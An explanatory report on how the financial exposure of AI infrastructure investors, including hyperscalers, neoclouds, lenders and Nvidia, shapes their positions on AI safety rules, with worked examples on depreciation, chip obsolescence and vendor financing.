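# How the Financial Exposure of AI Infrastructure Investors Shapes Their Stance on Safety Regulation

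## How AI infrastructure is paid for, and how a safety rule can change its value

AI infrastructure is the data centers, specialized chips, networking gear and power supply that companies use to train and run artificial intelligence. A small group of companies buys most of it, led by the hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies, such as Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet (Google's parent) and Meta. They deal with chipmakers such as Nvidia, AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, property developers, and the banks, funds and insurers that lend to all of them.

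Governments have begun to write safety rules for AI, which are legal duties intended to reduce serious harm, such as requirements to test models, report incidents or limit development. Many of the companies that build and finance AI infrastructure also lobby on those rules. Their financial exposure is what they stand to gain or lose if AI spending, chip prices or demand for AI change. People disagree about how far this exposure explains the positions they take. The first step in answering that question is to establish who owes what to whom, and when.

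### The size of the bill

Fitzgerald (2026) calculates in *Follow the CAPEX* that the combined capital spending (spending on long-lived assets) of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta was more than $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84 percent above the same quarter of 2025. The four companies have told investors to expect $720-740 billion for the full year: $220 billion at Amazon, $195-205 billion at Google, $170 billion at Microsoft and $135-145 billion at Meta. A little of this is not for AI, since Amazon's figure also covers its warehouses.

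The companies have promised far more than they have so far paid. In November 2026 the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, published its first close look at how companies finance data centers. *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports the Fed's totals for seven companies: the four above, the cloud and software company Oracle, and the chipmakers Nvidia and Broadcom. They had signed more than $1 trillion of leases that had not yet begun. They also had more than $2 trillion of take-or-pay contracts, under which the buyer pays whether or not it uses the capacity, and residual value guarantees, which are promises to make up the shortfall if an asset is worth less than an agreed sum at the end of a lease. The Fed added these up at face value, without discounting payments due years from now, so the $3 trillion is not directly comparable with the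 roughly $800 billion of debt on the companies' balance sheets.

Morgan Stanley's total, reported in Axios' *Why Big Tech's AI spending is bigger than you think* (2026), is nearly the same: $1.1 trillion of leases that have not yet begun and $1.7 trillion of commitments to buy chips, memory and networking gear. The two totals are only limited confirmation of each other, because both rely on the same disclosures from the same seven companies. Neither count shows when the companies must pay, and Axios pointed out that they could in theory renegotiate.

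Large technology companies' commitments to future leases and purchases have grown quickly. Early in 2026, the credit-rating firm Moody's counted $662 billion of leases not yet begun at the five largest hyperscalers (Fortune, 2026). By August, *AI data-centre race builds $1 trillion lease burden for Big Tech* (Murugaboopathy, 2026) put the figure for Microsoft, Meta, Oracle, Amazon and Alphabet at about $1.09 trillion. Microsoft's figure rose from $92.7 billion to $329.1 billion in one fiscal year, according to the debt-market news service 9fin. Google's purchase commitments rose from $72.5 billion in 2025 to $707 billion, according to Morgan Stanley.

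### From the investor to the chip

The simplest route for a dollar is through the buyer's own till. Cash from operations is what customers pay a company, less the cost of running the business, and hyperscalers had so much of it that they had little need to borrow until 2026. EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026) has the Fed's comparison with the telecom boom that began in the 1990s, when companies also raced to build networks ahead of demand. If a company buys chips with its own cash and the chips disappoint, shareholders lose and nobody defaults. That cushion is thinning. Myers West, in *Prepared Testimony and Statement for the Record*, told a US Senate committee in June 2026 that Morgan Stanley expected Big Tech to spend nearly $3 trillion through 2028 and to generate only half of that in cash. (Myers West co-directs the AI Now Institute, a research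 group critical of the industry.)

A company that runs short of cash can sell bonds, tradable loans that pay interest and return the sum borrowed on a set date. Borrowing for advanced computing passed $680 billion by October 2026, about five times the 2023 total. It made up about 31 percent of the investment-grade bonds (those that rating agencies consider unlikely to default) that companies outside finance issued this year, up from less than 6 percent in 2023. Most of the hyperscalers' bonds run for more than five years, according to *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026), a note from the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks. Some will therefore still need repaying when the chips they paid for are old.

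A lease shifts the borrowing from the hyperscaler to a property developer. The hyperscaler signs a contract to rent a data center that does not exist yet, and the developer borrows against that contract. Construction can start before the hyperscaler has paid anything or recorded a liability. The lender relies more on the hyperscaler's credit rating than on the developer's.

Many of these deals run through a special-purpose vehicle, a separate company set up to own one project and carry its debt. In the arrangement the BIS economists describe, several sponsors put in equity and the vehicle borrows the rest privately. The hyperscaler usually takes a minority stake, commits to a long lease or to buying the capacity, and may add guarantees. The vehicle uses the rent to service its debt. The hyperscaler thus replaces a large upfront payment with a stream of later ones, and most of the debt stays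 off its balance sheet. The economists call this "shadow borrowing".

Much of the lending to these vehicles is private credit: loans that funds make directly to borrowers, outside the public bond market. High-yield bond funds, life insurers and business development companies (investment funds that lend to smaller firms) hold the riskier slices. Private lenders also lend to neoclouds, newer companies such as CoreWeave that rent out AI chips and usually borrow heavily to buy them. Some neoclouds borrow against the chips they already own to buy the next batch. Heatmap's *A Backup Plan for the AI Boom* calls the danger of this obvious, since the collateral loses value each time a better chip comes out. Developers typically take a construction loan of four to six years and then replace it with a longer one, so they must find a willing lender twice. Banks are exposed to much of this borrowing.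 The Fed estimated that the largest US bank holding companies had close to $1 trillion in exposure to technology firms, data-center developers, financing vehicles, private credit and utilities.

The last funding route is vendor financing, in which a supplier lends to, invests in or guarantees the debts of its own customers. Nvidia has done all three. The customer often signs a compute commitment, a contract to buy or rent computing capacity in future years. *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks* (Vamvakidis and Wu, 2026) describes the International Monetary Fund's review of 14 such circular deals since 2023, which exchanged about $300 billion of equity and $650 billion of debt for promises of $1.4 trillion in future revenue. If one large customer falters, its suppliers lose sales at the same time as their stakes in it lose value and their loans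 to it become riskier.

Investors disagree about how dangerous this is. Myers West warned the Senate that the arrangement depends on the projected revenues of a handful of AI developers. Jan Frederik Slijkerman, a technology strategist at the bank ING, said in DW's *AI ecosystem's 'circular' investment* (2026) that he saw no systemic, industry-wide risk, because the largest companies have very strong finances. They can both be right, because Slijkerman's argument applies to Microsoft and Nvidia but much less to an insurer that holds the riskier debt of a single data center.

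Adding the bonds, leases and guarantees together would count some dollars twice, because the rent a hyperscaler pays under its lease also repays the developer's construction loan. Who wants which rules depends less on the totals than on who must keep paying if a project earns nothing and who stops being paid.

### Better AI and more widely used AI

Two kinds of AI progress affect these investors differently. Capability growth is how fast the strongest models improve, and diffusion is how fast and how widely people use existing AI. Most of the rent that repays data-center debt must eventually come from diffusion, as businesses and consumers pay to use models. Capability growth adds to that rent because training new models takes many chips and better models attract more users.

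A safety rule can slow capability growth without much effect on adoption, or the reverse. A cap on the size of training runs would restrain capability growth while hospitals and banks went on adopting existing models. A ban on AI in medical diagnosis would limit adoption but leave capability growth almost unaffected. An investor who needs to fill a data center for fifteen years therefore has more reason to fear the ban, while an AI developer whose share price assumes that it stays ahead has more reason to fear the cap. How much more depends on whether customers would keep increasing their use of AI if models stopped improving, which nobody has been able to test. A pause in frontier development would cost data center owners fairly little if use kept growing anyway, but a great deal if customers are placing today's orders mostly in expectation of next year's models.

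### Four ways a rule reaches an investor's returns

In a hypothetical example, a neocloud borrows $80 million for five years at 8 percent to buy chips, and pays its lender about $20 million a year. After paying for power and staff, it earns $25 million a year from renting out the chips. Over five years it earns $125 million, pays the lender about $100 million and keeps about $25 million.

**Demand for computing.** If a rule reduces the amount of AI that companies train or use, rents fall. A 10 percent fall costs the neocloud $12.5 million, half its profit, because its loan payments stay the same. Chipmakers also lose, as do lenders whose borrowers have no rich tenant. Contracts determine who absorbs the loss first. A landlord with a take-or-pay tenant keeps collecting rent, and the tenant pays for space it does not need. AI developers with few rental commitments can gain because they pay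 lower rents. A rule could also raise demand by making hospitals or banks trust AI enough to buy it, which would benefit everyone with capacity to sell.

The value of AI infrastructure depends partly on how fast its chips go out of date. If the neocloud can't rent out its chips in the fifth year, it loses $25 million of rent and its whole profit. Companies have to predict how long their chips will find customers when they choose a useful life, the number of years over which they spread an asset's cost in their accounts. Heatmap cites Nvidia's yearly release of new top-end chips as one reason that older ones lose value so fast. Chipmakers gain from quick replacement, while neoclouds, hyperscalers with large stocks of older chips, and lenders who hold those chips as collateral lose. Some AI investors might therefore prefer AI to advance more slowly. A cap on training runs would weaken demand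 for the newest chips, but older chips would still lose value if new ones also ran existing models at a lower cost.

**A rule can delay income while fixed payments fall due.** If the chips sit idle for the first year and age meanwhile, the neocloud again loses $25 million. Who bears the loss depends on what the rule delays. If it delays a model's release, the AI developer keeps paying its cloud provider for the computing it has reserved. If it delays a building, the tenant's lease may not have begun, so the property developer pays the interest, and a year's delay uses up a sixth to a quarter of a typical construction loan's term. Owners of data centers already in operation gain because space becomes scarcer. Delays also happen without regulation. Fitzgerald noted that in October 2026 Microsoft cut its spending forecast for the year by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering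 capacity.

**The cost of borrowing.** At 10 percent interest, the neocloud's payments come to about $105.5 million over the five years, and its profit drops to $19.5 million. A safety rule can have this effect without restricting any chips, if lenders expect more rules to follow and charge higher interest for the risk. Projects that earn their income later lose the most value. A payment of $100 due in ten years is worth about $61 today at a 5 percent interest rate and $51 at 7 percent, while the same payment due in two years falls only from $91 to $87. Gary Tan, a portfolio manager at Allspring Global Investments, told DW that AI cash flows are "long dated" and considered interest rates a bigger danger than circular deals. Holders of existing bonds lose when rates rise, and so do neoclouds and developers that must refinance. Lenders making new loans earn more, and cash-rich hyperscalers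 gain an advantage over rivals that have to borrow.

A lender, unlike a shareholder, can receive no more than its money back with interest, however well AI does, but it can still lose nearly all of what it lent. A rule that reduced the industry's profits in its best years and also made a disastrous accident less likely could therefore appeal to a company's lenders but not its shareholders. This is an inference from the terms of a loan, and it doesn't show whether any lender has lobbied for such a rule.

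### Rules on models, on exports and on buildings

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is the first US law aimed at the most advanced AI models. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers developers that train frontier models, meaning those that need very large amounts of computing. According to Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), developers' four main duties are to publish a framework for managing risk, post a report before releasing a new model, send assessments of catastrophic risk to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and report critical safety incidents. The law also protects whistleblowers. Developers have 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if harm is imminent, according to Fisher Phillips'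 *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. Some duties, such as the report on a new model, apply to every frontier developer, while others, including the published framework, apply only to large ones, which the law firm ZwillGen describes as those with more than $500 million in annual gross revenue.

New York's counterpart is the RAISE Act (Responsible AI Safety and Education Act), which takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 but objected that it was too vague, and in March 2026 she signed amendments that bring it close to SB 53. Frontier developers must file disclosures and report safety incidents, and large ones must also publish a risk framework and follow it, according to the law firm Davis Polk. The state's Department of Financial Services writes the detailed rules and enforces them, according to Davis Wright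 Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The department usually regulates banks and insurers, some of which presumably hold data-center debt.

The amendments also changed the definition of a large developer from one based on computing to one based on revenue, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. A start-up that trains a huge model on investors' money before it has many customers would have met the old definition but may not meet the new one.

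These two laws have mild effects through the four channels. They do not cap computing or model size, so they have almost no direct effect on demand, and a developer that prepares its paperwork early should lose little time. An investor might still care about them as a precedent for stricter laws, which would help explain the industry's interest in preemption, a federal law or order that overrides state laws on the same subject.

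Export rules mainly affect demand. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department began requiring licenses for sales of advanced AI chips to China, and it has revised the terms several times since. These limits reduce the chipmaker's pool of buyers but can leave more chips for US customers, which is why Nvidia and some of its customers have taken opposing sides on bills to tighten them.

Rules on building data centers affect investors mainly by delaying construction. Before the November 2026 election, Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, signed an executive order that gives municipalities more say and sets new requirements for data-center developers on energy costs, local consultation, jobs, transparency and the environment. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, limits like these could lead to fewer new data centers and less computing for AI companies, and then to doubts about borrowing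 and share prices based on expected fast growth. Shapiro's order is a safety rule only in a loose sense, because it concerns electricity bills and neighbors more than catastrophic harm, but it could still cost an investor more than SB 53 does.

### Why a firm might welcome a rule

A company may benefit from regulation that raises its own costs. *Raising Rivals' Costs*, a 1983 paper by Steven Salop and David Scheffman, showed that a dominant firm can profit from an industry-wide cost if the market price rises by more than the firm's average cost does. Suppose compliance costs every AI developer $20 million a year. That is 4 percent of sales for a developer with $500 million in revenue and 0.04 percent for one with $50 billion. If weaker rivals drop out and prices rise by 0.1 percent, the larger developer collects an extra $50 million and comes out $30 million ahead. SB 53 doesn't fit this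 pattern well because its heaviest duties apply only to developers above a revenue threshold, so the burden relative to revenue is greatest for those that have just crossed it.

Bruce Yandle, an economist who had worked at the US Federal Trade Commission, published a different account in the same year under the title "Bootleggers and Baptists". His example was the law that closes liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists support it on moral grounds, which gives politicians a respectable reason to vote for it. Bootleggers support it because they sell more when the legal shops are shut. The two groups need not ever meet. In AI policy, the Baptists might be researchers who fear catastrophe, and the bootleggers might be companies that would lose less from a safety rule than their competitors. The two are harder to tell apart when one company plays both parts, since its executives may sincerely fear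 AI and also profit from the rule they propose.

Both theories are weak because they can explain nearly any position after the fact. A company's support for a rule can be explained as an attempt to raise its rivals' costs, and its opposition as an attempt to protect its own profits. Four comparisons make these explanations easier to refute.

One way to test whether money drives a company's stance is to check whether the stance changes when its financial exposure does. Exposure changed by unusually large amounts in 2026, as with the roughly tenfold rise in Google's purchase commitments. But the politics of AI and the models changed in the same months, so a shift in position proves little without some sign of what prompted it.

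Another is whether the more exposed companies lobby harder. Comparing total lobbying spending is misleading because big companies have big exposure and also lobby on taxes, antitrust and much else. The comparison has to adjust for company size and, where disclosures permit, separate spending by subject.

US securities law penalizes companies that mislead investors about material risks, while claims made in lobbying meetings carry much less legal danger. If executives tell lawmakers that a bill would cripple their company but don't tell shareholders so, the lobbying claim is less credible. The omission is suggestive at most, because lawyers write the risk sections of filings and tend to list every conceivable threat in the same flat tone.

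The financial explanation is hardest to defend when two companies with similar exposure take opposite stances. Such a case would mean that something besides money, perhaps the founders' beliefs or the customers they court, determines their stances. But companies that owe similar totals can have different contracts. If two developers each owe $100 billion for computing and only one can resell what it does not use, a delay that it could absorb might ruin the other.

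## Amazon, Meta and the dispute over how long AI servers last

Owners of large stocks of older chips are the AI infrastructure investors most likely to gain from slower AI progress, if any would. Amazon and Meta own two of the largest stocks of these chips. In January 2025, Amazon cut its estimate of how long some of its server equipment lasts, while Meta raised its estimate for its servers.

### From a server's life to a company's profit

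Depreciation spreads a server's price over its useful life, usually in equal annual charges against profit. If a company buys $100 billion of servers and expects to use them for six years, it charges $16.7 billion a year. The annual charge would be $20 billion over five years or $25 billion over four. Choosing six years instead of four therefore adds $8.3 billion to reported pre-tax profit in each of the first four years, although the company spends the same amount on the servers.

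The gain on a single batch of servers later reverses. The charges add up to $100 billion either way, so a company that chose six years still has to charge $16.7 billion in each of years five and six, when a company that chose four has nothing left to charge. But a company that buys more servers every year always has new batches in their early years, when the longer schedule lowers the charges, so its reported gain can last as long as its purchases keep growing.

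If the company later revises its estimate of how long the servers will last, US accounting rules require it to leave past years unchanged and spread the remaining cost over the remaining life. After three years on a six-year schedule, $50 billion of the original $100 billion is left. If the company then shortens its estimate to five years in total, it must record $25 billion of depreciation in each of the next two years. If it shortens the estimate to four, it must record the whole $50 billion in one year.

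### Longer lives until 2024, then a split

Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle have all lengthened the estimated useful lives of their servers and networking equipment in recent years, most of them more than once. Cooper's *Hyperscaler depreciation* (2026) notes that three or four years was once common and five or six is now normal. Amazon attributed its 2022 extension to improvements in its hardware, software and data center designs. Hudson Labs' *Amazon Server and Networking Equipment Useful Life Changes* collects the filings in which Amazon reports how each change affected its profit. Alphabet's 2023 extension added about $3 billion to its earnings guidance, according to Elder's *Big tech's $680bn buy-now-book-later problem*.

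| Company | From | Change in server life | Disclosed effect in the first year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | January 2022 | 4 to 5 years | Depreciation down $3.6 billion |
| Microsoft | July 2022 | 4 to 6 years | Operating income up $3.7 billion |
| Alphabet | January 2023 | 4 to 6 years | Expected earnings up about $3 billion |
| Amazon | January 2024 | 5 to 6 years | Depreciation down $3.2 billion |
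| Amazon | January 2025 | 6 to 5 years, for a subset | Depreciation up $1.4 billion |
| Meta | January 2025 | 4-5 to 5.5 years, for most | Depreciation down $2.9 billion |

Amazon's 2025 change was the first large one to shorten the assumed life of servers. In its *Notes to Consolidated Financial Statements* for 2025, Amazon attributed the change to the "increased pace of technology development, particularly in the area of artificial intelligence". The change reduced net income by $1.0 billion, or 10 cents a share. It added $217 million to depreciation in the first quarter, $280 million in the second, $392 million in the third and, by subtraction, about $500 million in the fourth. The effect grew because Amazon also applied the shorter life to equipment it bought during the year. Amazon has not disclosed which machines are in the subset, though its explanation suggests they are those that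 run AI.

Amazon also decided late in 2024 to retire some servers and networking equipment early. That cost it about $920 million in the fourth quarter, and it expected the decision to reduce operating income by another $0.6 billion in 2025. These charges are better evidence that chips were aging quickly than the change in useful life, because Amazon was actually retiring machines. Even so, the shorter life reversed less than half of the $3.2 billion that the previous year's extension had added.

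Meta raised the estimated life of "most servers and network assets" to 5.5 years. According to Hudson Labs' *Meta's Server Useful Life Went 4 to 5 to 5.5 Years*, which reproduces the text of Meta's annual report, the change reduced depreciation in 2025 by $2.92 billion and raised net income by $2.59 billion, or $1.00 a share. The effect per share was ten times Amazon's, in the opposite direction. The two figures aren't quite comparable, because Meta counted only equipment in service at the end of 2024, while Amazon included its 2025 purchases. Meta's servers and network assets rose from $68.4 billion to $98.0 billion at cost during 2025, according to edgar.tools' *Meta Platforms, Inc. PP&E Disclosure*, so the longer life presumably raised Meta's 2025 profit by more than the company reported.

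The change covered Meta's AI servers, though the company's annual report does not make this clear. The report refers to "most" servers, which could mean older machines that run Facebook and Instagram, and it does not list AI servers separately. On Meta's *Fourth Quarter 2024 Results Conference Call* (2025), chief financial officer Susan Li told investors that the company expected to use "both our non-AI and AI servers" for longer, approximately five and a half years, before replacing them. The word "most" still leaves room for exceptions, which Meta has not listed.

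Amazon and Meta could both be right. A useful life is a company's estimate of how long it will use its equipment, as Cooper points out, and different replacement plans can justify different numbers. Amazon's cloud customers can ask for newer chips, while Meta uses most of its chips itself and can move older ones from training models to easier work, such as choosing which ads to show.

The companies still used these estimates in their most recent annual reports, for 2025. Amazon lists five to six years for servers and networking equipment, and Meta lists 5.5 years for most of its own. Microsoft and Alphabet were still using six years in June 2026, according to Li Jia (2026) on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. The same article also gives six years for Meta, which Meta's annual report contradicts. CoreWeave, the largest neocloud, has used six years since 2023.

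More money now depends on estimates of how long servers last, even where those estimates have not changed. Li Jia put the combined yearly depreciation of Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta at about $116 billion, nearly double that of two years earlier. At Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, depreciation rose from $2.8 billion (11 percent of sales) in the first quarter of 2024 to $7.3 billion (19 percent) in the first quarter of 2026.

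### Burry's $176 billion

In November 2025 Michael Burry, the investor known for betting against the US housing market before the 2008 crisis, accused the hyperscalers of inflating their profits by overestimating how long their equipment would last. He called this "one of the more common frauds of the modern era". Techstrong's *Tech Investor Michael Burry Alleges Accounting Irregularities at Hyperscalers* reported that he found it contradictory for companies to lengthen their estimates of server life while buying more and more Nvidia chips, which have a product cycle of two to three years. He estimated that the industry would understate depreciation by about $176 billion between 2026 and 2028.

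The estimate comes to about $59 billion a year. A gap of that size would arise if companies spread the cost of $350 billion of servers over six years but the servers lasted only three. That amount is plausible, since the four largest buyers plan to spend more than $700 billion on all kinds of equipment and buildings in 2026 alone. If the same servers last five years, though, the gap shrinks to about $12 billion a year, or $35 billion over the three years the estimate covers. The estimate therefore depends almost entirely on whether AI chips are still useful after three years.

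Burry's argument for a three-year lifespan is weak because companies can keep using old chips after better ones come out. In a seven-page memo to Wall Street analysts responding to Burry and other critics, Nvidia pointed out that customers were still running its A100 chips, released in 2020, at high utilization. According to Bloomberg's *Burry Defends His Nvidia Criticism as Company Pushes Back* (2025), Burry stood by his analysis.

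Nvidia had interests on both sides of the dispute. If investors believe that chips last, Nvidia's customers report higher profits and find it easier to borrow against their chips. But Nvidia also has to persuade those customers to buy the next generation. At its developer conference in March 2025, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, joked that once the new Blackwell chips were shipping in volume, "you couldn't give Hoppers away", referring to the generation between the A100 and Blackwell.

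Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, returned to the question at the DealBook Summit in November 2026, arguing that software can keep older hardware productive for longer. In *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* (2026), the accounting scholar Shivaram Rajgopal accepts that old chips keep working but denies that this settles how to account for them. He separates whether companies spread the cost too slowly from whether the chips earn enough to justify the spending, since a company could estimate a chip's useful life accurately even if the chip was a bad purchase.

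Cooper rejects the charge of misreporting for two further reasons. A company that plans to sell its servers after three years should subtract the expected sale price before it spreads the cost, so depreciation charges may differ less between short and long lives than the lives themselves do. Managers also have to explain any later correction to investors, as Amazon did with its $920 million. This second check is slow, and an executive rewarded for this year's profit may not mind leaving a correction to a successor.

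Cooper does think that the accounts may overstate profits in the early years, because US rules, unlike international ones, don't require a company to depreciate each significant part of an asset over its own life. Suppose a $100 server contains $60 of chips that last three years and $40 of other parts that last six. A company that depreciates them separately charges about $27 a year for the first three years, compared with $20 if it depreciates the whole server over five years. Burry may therefore be right that early profits are too high, even if nobody has committed fraud.

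### What an old chip is worth

The useful life Amazon assigns to its servers does not affect its cash flow, because it pays for servers when it buys them and tax authorities use their own depreciation schedules. Free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and capital spending, does not count depreciation. Chang (2026) reported in *AI's payback math* that Amazon's free cash flow turned negative in the year to June 2026, for the first time since 2023. In the year to September it was minus $42.4 billion, according to D'Innocenzio (2026) in *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*.

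Economic life is the period over which a chip is worth running. It affects cash flow because it determines how much rent the chip earns and when its owner must buy a replacement. Susan Li referred to both economic and accounting life when she told Meta's investors that keeping servers longer would reduce capital spending and depreciation. The reduction in capital spending would save cash, but only if Meta does keep the servers that long.

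Rental demand and prices give outsiders some evidence of how long chips stay economically useful. CoreWeave's chief executive, Michael Intrator, told CNBC in November 2025 that customers had booked all of its A100s. He said that when a contract for a batch of H100s, Nvidia's leading chip of 2022, ran out, CoreWeave immediately rented them out again at 95 percent of the original price. Intrator had good reason to pick his best example, since CoreWeave borrows heavily to buy chips. Amazon's prices give more mixed evidence. In June 2025 AWS cut the rental prices of machines built on A100s and H100s by up to 45 percent, and in January 2026 it raised the price of reserving some of its Nvidia machines by about 15 percent. Because the cut and the increase came within eight months, they reflect a glut and then a shortage as well as the chips' age.

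Resale prices are less helpful. Rajgopal describes the market for used AI chips as thin and warns that prices at any one moment can mislead in either direction. For a company that never sells its chips, such as Meta, a resale price is at best a cross-check. The cash the chips earn inside the business matters more, but outsiders cannot see that figure. Rajgopal also points out that the cost of the same computing power is falling fast, so a chip can be economically obsolete while it still runs all day. Full utilization is good evidence against Burry's three-year estimate, but it does not show that the owner will recover what it paid.

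### How slower progress could pay

In an illustrative, undiscounted example, a chip earns its owner $16,000 in its first year and 30 percent less each year after that, as better chips and models arrive. If slower progress in models reduces the yearly decline to 20 percent, the chip earns more in every year after the first.

| Year | Earnings falling 30% a year | Earnings falling 20% a year |
|---|---|---|
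| 1 | $16,000 | $16,000 |
| 2 | $11,200 | $12,800 |
| 3 | $7,840 | $10,240 |
| 4 | $5,488 | $8,192 |
| 5 | $3,842 | $6,554 |
| Total | about $44,400 | about $53,800 |

The owner gains about $9,400, or 21 percent. If the chip cost $40,000, the surplus over that price more than triples, from $4,400 to $13,800, before power and staff costs.

But slower progress could also reduce demand for computing. Suppose it lowers the chip's earnings by the same percentage every year. A 17.5 percent drop would cancel the owner's gain, because 82.5 percent of $53,800 is $44,400, and a larger drop would leave the owner worse off. At a 10 percent discount rate, the break-even drop falls to about 16 percent, because most of the gain comes in the last three years.

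The example also shows why a chip's accounting life is a poor guide to its value. Over a five-year life, the owner of the $40,000 chip charges $8,000 a year. With earnings falling by 30 percent a year, it makes a profit in the first two years, roughly breaks even in the third and loses money in the last two, even though it has estimated the life correctly. After three years the chip is still on its books at $16,000 but will earn only $9,300 more. US rules would call for a write-down if the company tested that chip by itself. But companies usually test groups of assets together, so strong earnings from newer chips can hide the shortfall.

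A seller of new chips wants old ones to lose value quickly. Suppose customers run 100,000 of the seller's chips and replace each one when it earns less than $3,500 a year, because a new chip would make better use of the same power and space. If earnings fall by 30 percent a year, a chip lasts five years and customers buy 20,000 replacements a year. If they fall by 20 percent, it lasts seven years and customers buy about 14,300. The seller loses 29 percent of its replacement orders even though demand for AI has not changed. A fall in demand would cost it more, so it has no equivalent of the owner's 17.5 percent cushion.

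The weakest step in the example is the link between model progress and the yearly fall in earnings. Much of that fall happens because Nvidia releases more efficient chips, which a cap on training runs would not stop. Better models can even make old chips more valuable, since a chip that runs a more useful model can earn more per hour, and Nadella's argument about software supports this. It is therefore generous to assume that a rule affecting only models would reduce the yearly fall from 30 percent to 20. A rule that slowed the release of new chips would fit the example much better, but neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act does that.

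### Did any owner ask for slower progress?

If aging chips shaped companies' policy positions, Amazon would be a likely place to see it. It owned an enormous fleet, had told shareholders that the pace of AI was shortening the life of some of it, and had lost $1 billion of net income as a result. Yet in its filings Amazon treats the pace of AI as a cost of doing business. On the October 2026 earnings call, its chief executive, Andy Jassy, kept to his plan to spend $220 billion on capital projects that year, up from $128 billion in 2025. He expected AWS sales to grow by 40 percent in each of the next two years and said of the new capacity, "Customers are gobbling it up". Amazon also expected its spending to rise significantly in 2027, according to Bao's (2026) report on the call for Wallstreetcn. Neither D'Innocenzio nor Bao reports Jassy expressing a wish for slower progress.

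Meta's behavior supports the same conclusion. On the call at which Susan Li announced the longer server lives, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg predicted that an AI agent able to code as well as a good mid-level engineer would arrive in 2025. He expected the first company to build one to gain a meaningful advantage, and he wanted Meta's next model, Llama 4, to lead the field. The longer server lives helped Meta fund this effort, since Li presented them as one of several ways to hold down costs. In Meta (2026), the company's third-quarter results from October 2026, Zuckerberg celebrated what he called its first frontier model, although costs had risen by 68 percent in a year and the operating margin had halved to 20 percent. Meta's election spending has gone to candidates friendly to the AI industry, which is hard to reconcile with wanting rules that slow the industry down.

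One explanation is that both companies own much more than old chips. Amazon holds a large stake in Anthropic. In 2025 it recorded gains of $5.6 billion from converting part of that investment into shares and $7.7 billion from rising prices of private holdings, mostly Anthropic. The $1 billion from shorter server lives is small next to these gains. The value of Anthropic's shares depends heavily on its models continuing to improve. Amazon is also becoming a chip seller. Jassy said on the October call, as Bao reported, that the company intended to offer Trainium, the AI chip it designs, outside its own cloud by the end of 2027. This gives Amazon some of the same interest Nvidia has in chips being replaced quickly.

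At the end of March 2026, Meta had $237.67 billion of non-cancelable contracts, mostly for cloud capacity, servers and network equipment, according to its *Commitments and Contingencies* (2026). It had another $182.88 billion of leases that had not yet begun. Rapid progress in chips benefits a company that is still buying, as Meta is, because each dollar buys more computing, but the benefit is smaller where the company has already agreed on the price and hardware.

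Future growth also outweighs what an owner could save by using its existing chips for longer. In the autumn of 2026, AWS was selling at a rate of $184 billion a year. In two years that would reach about $361 billion if it grew by 40 percent a year, or $311 billion if it grew by 30 percent. If slower AI progress cost AWS those ten points of growth, its annual sales would be $50 billion lower by then. Using its older chips for longer would have to save a great deal to make up for that.

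Companies can also protect themselves from obsolescence without government help. Amazon retired equipment early and shortened its estimates of how long servers last. Nadella said in a November 2025 interview that Microsoft had spaced out its purchases to avoid years of depreciation on a single generation of chips. A company keeps the whole benefit of spacing out its purchases, whereas successful lobbying for slower progress would also help every rival that owned old chips and would annoy shareholders who had bought the stock for its growth.

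No known earnings call, filing or lobbying record shows Amazon, Meta or any other large owner of older chips favoring slower AI progress to protect the chips' value. Their silence on earnings calls is weak evidence that they don't hold this view, because an executive who did would be unwise to tell investors. Lobbying reports would not reveal it either, because US law requires companies to list the bills and subjects on which they lobbied, but not which side they took or why. The companies' spending is stronger evidence. An owner that hoped for a slowdown would have a reason to hold back on new chips, and Amazon and Meta were buying them at a record pace.

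## Nvidia: guaranteeing the debts of its own customers

Amazon and Meta lose money as their Nvidia chips age, while Nvidia earns most when customers replace chips often. Nvidia therefore has a clearer interest in fast AI progress than any owner of old chips has in slow progress. Over the past two years, however, Nvidia has bought shares in many of its customers and begun to guarantee some of their debts. Shareholders and guarantors lose money when a customer overreaches, so these roles could in principle make Nvidia more cautious than an ordinary seller.

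Nvidia gives guarantees because some of its customers want more computing than lenders will finance. In its report for the quarter that ended in July 2026, Nvidia (2026) explains that AI developers and smaller cloud companies have heavy demand but cannot get long contracts and cheap credit on their own. Nvidia promises to cover part of the loss if such a customer stops paying. With that promise, lenders finance a data center, and the customer fills it with Nvidia chips. Nvidia books the sale and can use some of the profit to support another guarantee or investment. Critics call this circular financing because the seller helps create the demand that it reports as revenue.

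### The Ohio campus

The largest example is the PORTS-Pike campus in Pike County, Ohio. Nvidia (2026) announced the deal in August. SB Energy, a developer backed by the Japanese investment group SoftBank, will build, own and run the data centers, and OpenAI will rent them for 20 years. Nvidia will provide what it calls credit support, which should make it easier for SB Energy to borrow the construction money. Nvidia also agreed to invest $1.5 billion in SB Energy, in which OpenAI already held shares.

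| Party | What it provides | What it owes | What it gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB Energy | Land, power and buildings | Repayment of its construction debt | Rent for 20 years |
| OpenAI | A long lease, and later the chips | Rent and power payments | Computing capacity |
| Lenders | Construction money | Nothing further | Interest |
| Nvidia | Guarantees of up to $105 billion, and $1.5 billion for shares in SB Energy | Payment if OpenAI defaults | Near-exclusive right to supply the site |

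The first stage covers about 4.25 gigawatts of computing equipment, and Nvidia has an option to support roughly 3.8 more. The guarantee covers land, power and the shell of the building. OpenAI has to fund the chips separately, and they will cost more than everything Nvidia has guaranteed.

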